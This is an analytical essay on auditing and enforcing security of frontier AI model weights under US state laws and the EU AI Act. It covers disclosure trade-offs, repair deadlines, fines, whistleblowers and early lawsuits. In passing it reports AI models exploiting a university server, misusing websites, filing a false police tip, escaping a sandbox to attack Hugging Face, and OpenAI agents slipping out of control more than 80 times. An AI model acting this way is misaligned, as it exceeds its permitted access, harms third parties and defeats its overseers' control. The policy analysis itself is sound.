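There are no official summaries of incidents yet. California must produce them from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and they must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security. Because the definition of an incident is narrow, the first summary might contain none, but that would not prove that nothing went wrong.

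The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public incident monitor that is broader but less reliable. Its entry on the three intrusions, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is labelled "AI generated". Because the monitor draws on news reports, it can't include an incident that a company keeps secret.

### How much disclosure helps attackers

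Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of most of the organisations whose websites its models had misused. The company said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that they had asked not to be named. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, announced their own case before Anthropic did, "in the interests of full government transparency and accountability", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

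Both decisions make sense. One of Anthropic's models had found a flaw that let it run commands on a university's server. Anyone who learned the university's name before the flaw was repaired could have tried to exploit it too. The police website had no such flaw, since the model only filled in a public form there.

The American electricity industry has argued for years about whether to make security violations public. In 2019, staff of the federal energy regulator and NERC, the industry's standards body, proposed publishing the names of companies that broke the cybersecurity standards, the standards they broke, and the penalties. Supporters thought the public should know which companies had weak security. Many companies objected that a list of violators would help attackers choose targets. In September 2020, the staff dropped the proposal and decided to keep all filings about these violations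 confidential, because even redacted versions could reveal too much when combined with other information.

That argument is weaker for frontier developers. A list of the weakest power companies would save an attacker a lot of searching because there are thousands of them, but there are only a few frontier developers, and every capable intelligence service already knows their names. Such a service would instead benefit from details about where the weights are, how staff access them and which security flaws haven't been fixed.

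Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works, as long as the keys remain secret. The legal scholar Peter Swire qualified this in a 2004 paper, arguing that secrecy is more useful when attackers get few chances and can't easily learn from failed attempts than when they can probe a system repeatedly. AI developers face both situations. Thousands of people can test a public login page, so hiding its design achieves little, but a thief might get only one chance to enter a data centre, so its floor plan should stay secret.

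Secrecy also has drawbacks. If nobody outside a developer can see that it left a fault open for a year, customers and investors can't press it to pay for the repair, and other developers can't learn from the mistake. The best compromise is usually to delay publication until the repair has passed a retest, with a time limit so that the developer can't use an unfinished repair as a reason to keep the fault secret indefinitely.

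### What an audit summary can safely publish

The table applies this to an audit of access to weights. The figures are invented and follow the earlier example of a developer that grants access 10,000 times a year.

| Subject | Safe to publish | Keep in the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The audit covered all stored weights at five sites, including backups, but not one supplier | Addresses, network diagrams and the supplier's name |
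| Criteria | The full text of the two-approval rule and its pass rule | The settings and version of the approval software |
| Attackers | The company aims to withstand criminal groups and insiders, but not foreign states | The attack routes that worry the company most |
| Evidence | A program checked all 10,000 grants, and the auditor examined 60 by hand | The logs and the names of staff |
| Findings | Three grants had only one approval; the longest lasted three weeks | How each person got around the rule, until the repair passes a retest |
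| Test attack | Whether the testers copied the decoy file and how long the company took to notice, after the retest | The route they took and the alarms they avoided |
| Repairs | Two repairs are complete and one is 40 days late | Which system still has the fault |
| Limits | The company refused one request for documents, which lowered the auditor's confidence | The contents of the documents |
| Redactions | The number, subject and reason for each, and whether the auditor thinks they change the picture | The redacted text |

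A reader could learn from the middle column that the developer broke its own rule three times, is late with one repair and doesn't claim to stop foreign states. A thief would learn that a fault exists somewhere, but would still have to find it.

A few entries need judgement because readers could combine them with what they already know. Leaving out the supplier's name won't hide its identity if no other company could hold the missing copies. "One repair is 40 days late" might reveal too much if earlier reports described the fault. Before publication, someone on the security team should therefore read the summary alongside the company's previous reports, job advertisements and conference talks to see what a spy could infer.

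The Illinois report must list the names of the audit team, but whether to publish them is harder to decide, because spies could also use them to choose whom to bribe or hack. The developer could name the firm and the lead auditor, publish all declared conflicts of interest, and redact the junior staff's names until the team's access has ended.

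## Acting on what the audit finds

A developer could publish an honest audit summary and still leave a fault the auditor found in place for another year. Even the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, which requires a yearly audit, doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommended improvements. The bill sets no deadline for repairs and requires no retest. Repairs therefore depend on the company's own procedures and on the consequences of ignoring an auditor.

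### From finding to closure

Suppose an auditor discovers that a contractor had access to a model's weights for three weeks with only one valid approval, because the approval software had counted two accounts belonging to the same engineer as two people. The company should end the access the same day, check whether the contractor copied anything and preserve the logs, even if the auditor has not yet issued a grade.

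By 6 March the auditor has graded the finding as critical. The company then has a week to write a corrective action plan, which should state:

- the cause, which is that the software checks accounts rather than people;
- the repair, which links every account to a staff record and rejects a second approval from the same person;
- the owner, in this case the chief information security officer;
- the deadline, 12 April;
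- a temporary safeguard, such as a daily comparison of new approvals with staff records;
- the evidence that would justify closing the finding.

A plan that only promised to retrain the approvers would be weak, since the software would still accept the same mistake.

On 12 April the auditor repeats the test that failed. If the system passes, the finding stays open for the month of follow-up checks described earlier. The auditor or the internal audit team should then close it, rather than the owner, who looks better with fewer open findings.

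If the repair is late, the head of the internal team should tell the board committee within two working days. The committee can halt new grants of access to the model or approve a later date in writing, with the temporary safeguard still in place. A second missed deadline should be reported to the regulator. Managers sometimes accept a risk instead of fixing the flaw, but only the committee should be able to accept risks involving access to weights, and its acceptance should expire after, say, 90 days.

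Directors should be wary of the percentage of findings closed. A company that has closed 19 of 20 findings can report 95 per cent, even if the one still open is the contractor's access. The age of the oldest open critical finding is a better measure.

Regulators in other industries also concentrate on repairs. Mitch and colleagues found that organisations subject to the rules for health data, chemical plants and federal cloud services often had to carry out repair plans with deadlines to stay in good standing. Regulators mostly reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. This approach is reasonable for companies that cooperate, as long as those that don't can expect harsher treatment.

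### What regulators can do

The harsher tools are penalties, the loss of a benefit and public disclosure. Wilful violations of the health data rules can lead to prison. The federal cloud programme can withdraw a provider's authorisation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's operating licence. The commission publishes its enforcement actions, and the health department lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a website nicknamed the "wall of shame".

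The American AI laws rely mainly on fines. The figures below come from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the Illinois bill, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three state laws.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can act |
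|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General only |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Same as New York, plus $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney General only; the emergency agency imposes the daily penalty |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |

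In California and Illinois, a large developer risks a fine if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, it also risks a fine if it does not have the yearly audit. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty sections do not mention these developers. Those sections also do not let the state order a repair or suspend a model.

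The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a risk. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets it restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. The White House accord carries no penalties, according to the National Law Review article.

A better response to most findings about weight security than suspending the whole model would be an order halting new grants of access, and transfers to new sites, until the repair passes a retest. Suspension would cut off customers and leave the weights just as exposed on the company's servers.

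### Whether the fines are large enough

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Suppose a security control costs $20 million, and a company without it has an even chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is:

0.5 × $3 million = $1.5 million

A company that considered only the fine would save $18.5 million on average by not implementing the control. The table repeats the calculation for other fines, assuming the control costs 20 million in each fine's currency.

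| Case | Maximum fine | Expected fine at an even chance | Chance of a fine that would justify the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | None: even a certain fine is cheaper |
| State law, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | None |
| EU, turnover of €500 million | €15 million | €7.5 million | None |
| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €150 million | About 7 per cent |

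The state fines could be larger if a court counted violations separately. Three unapproved grants might cost $7 million in Illinois ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others), or $1 million if the court treated the software error behind them as one violation. The act doesn't specify which count is right. Even a $7 million fine would be much less than the cost of the control.

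A company also has its own reasons to prevent theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, and the control makes a theft one percentage point less likely. The control is then worth $10 million to the developer, or $11.5 million including the expected fine, which is still $8.5 million less than it costs. If the same theft would also do $5 billion of damage to other people, the control is worth another $50 million to them. Its total benefit would then clearly exceed its cost, but the developer would still lose money by buying it.

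Customers could close this gap. If the developer had a 20 per cent chance of losing a contract worth $50 million in profit because it lacked the control, the control would be worth another $10 million to it. A bank or government department could require an AAL-2 audit in its contract and reserve the right to end the contract if a critical repair is late. Contracts can also carry larger penalties than the AI laws. ILC Dover and its affiliate paid $13 million over their alleged claims about security, more than four times Illinois's maximum penalty for one violation.

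Liability to victims is less dependable. The Illinois act doesn't let private citizens sue under it, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Someone harmed with a stolen model would have to prove where the model came from, and a competent spy would try to hide that. Insurers could charge less to cover well-protected weights and insist on audits, but they may not cover the worst case. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks.

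Mitch and colleagues expect public disclosure to work best where trust matters and where customers or courts can punish a company. AI developers partly fit this description, but customers can't react to a finding the developer has redacted. The simplest improvement would be for states to base fines on revenue, as the EU does, and to add a power to order repairs. Fines would then grow with the company, and a repair order would work even if the company was willing to pay the fine.

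### When an audit report becomes evidence

The state laws also punish false or misleading statements. In Illinois, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer could still break it if an executive sincerely believed a false statement but never checked it.

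An audit report can show what a developer knew and when. Suppose a developer announces in January that two people approve every grant of access to its weights, and on 20 March its auditor reports that a contractor got access without both approvals. The January statement may be exempt as a good-faith mistake if the developer had tested the control and found nothing wrong. If the developer repeats the claim in April, it will struggle to argue good faith. Its lawyers should compare its public security claims with each new audit report and correct any that are no longer true.

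The statement must also be materially false. If the only exception was an engineer's two-hour access to files nobody opened, a court might decide the exception made no difference to the reader. The court would find it much harder to dismiss a contractor's three weeks of access to a leading model.

A favourable audit can help the company's defence, since relying on a competent auditor is often reasonable, but only within the audit's scope. If the auditor never visited a supplier that held a copy of the weights, the company cannot use the report to defend a claim about "all copies".

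### The temptation to record less

Companies may respond to these risks by writing less down. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give an outside firm's report on the causes of a data breach to customers who were suing over it. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods later found in interviews with lawyers, insurers and investigators that lawyers often limited what investigators wrote after a breach so that opponents in court could not obtain it. An AI developer might similarly ask its auditor for spoken rather than written advice, or delete access logs after a month.

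This concern is serious, but it's a weak argument for keeping the state fines low. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue has more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers than from a $1 million fine, so a smaller fine would hardly change what it records.

Regulators can instead penalize companies for missing records. The draft two-approval rule above requires companies to keep logs for two years, so a missing log would itself be a finding. Regulators should also reduce fines for faults that a company finds, reports and repairs itself. Similarly, pilots in the United States can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to a confidential system within ten days. A company that hid a fault or failed to repair it after a warning shouldn't get the reduced fine.

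### Employees who report problems

An auditor may never find an unrecorded copy of the weights, but the engineers who made it know it exists. Suppose ten of them know, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 89 per cent. These figures are probably too optimistic because real colleagues influence one another, but they show why protecting employees can be an inexpensive way to detect violations.

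Illinois protects "covered employees", those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the emergency agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting.

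Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it. Sharing the reports could give a board committee information that managers would prefer to leave out.

The definition probably covers a security engineer who guards the weights, but it may not cover a programmer who happens to notice a shared password. The state's general whistleblower law may protect employees the definition leaves out. Contractors are in a weaker position because the act refers only to employees. Yet the people who misused their access to Anthropic's models in 2026 worked for outside vendors, where their colleagues might have been the first to notice. The list of recipients also omits journalists and the external auditor. Adding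 the auditor would be sensible because tips would help the auditor decide where to look.

Employees also need a remedy if the company punishes them anyway. In California they can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that the act lets them obtain only court orders and legal fees. A court might order the company to reinstate someone, but many people would hesitate to risk a well-paid career for that. The US securities regulator, by contrast, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases.

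### The people who enforce the rules

A regulator can end up with very few investigators for the number of organisations it oversees. The office that enforces American health data rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023. At its low point it had 60 for more than a million organisations, or one for roughly every 17,000.

AI regulators have far fewer companies to watch, but each is large, secretive and technically difficult to investigate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began in August. That may be enough to question a few leading developers, but probably not to inspect all of them in depth.

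California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* describes a new programme for AI oversight and accountability that Bonta told Reuters about in February 2026. Neither article gives a headcount or budget.

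Like New York, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervising them, which protects the supervising agency from some budget cuts. But the money goes to the state's emergency agency, and only the Attorney General can sue a developer for violating its framework. The state could therefore receive excellent reports and still lack the lawyers and engineers to act on them.

### The first cases

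No public enforcement case so far concerns stolen weights, and none of the cases below had led to a fine by early December 2026. The first public test of California's AI safety law was the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI violated it with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk but argued that its framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

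The attack on Hugging Face produced a stronger response. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody died or was hurt and the harm was not catastrophic. Fifteen states still demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

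The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

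According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that California's suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as separate violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both, the penalty would be about $3.5 million. The state also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits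 from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies could matter more than the penalties.

Private groups have also used the unfair competition law. In November, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than money. The suit avoids SB 53's limit on who can enforce it, but private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

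The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. In one set, the office asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. This may be the closest any regulator has come to questioning developers about the security of model weights under an AI law. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

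The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in October about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts some research, but the sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during the companies' internal work.
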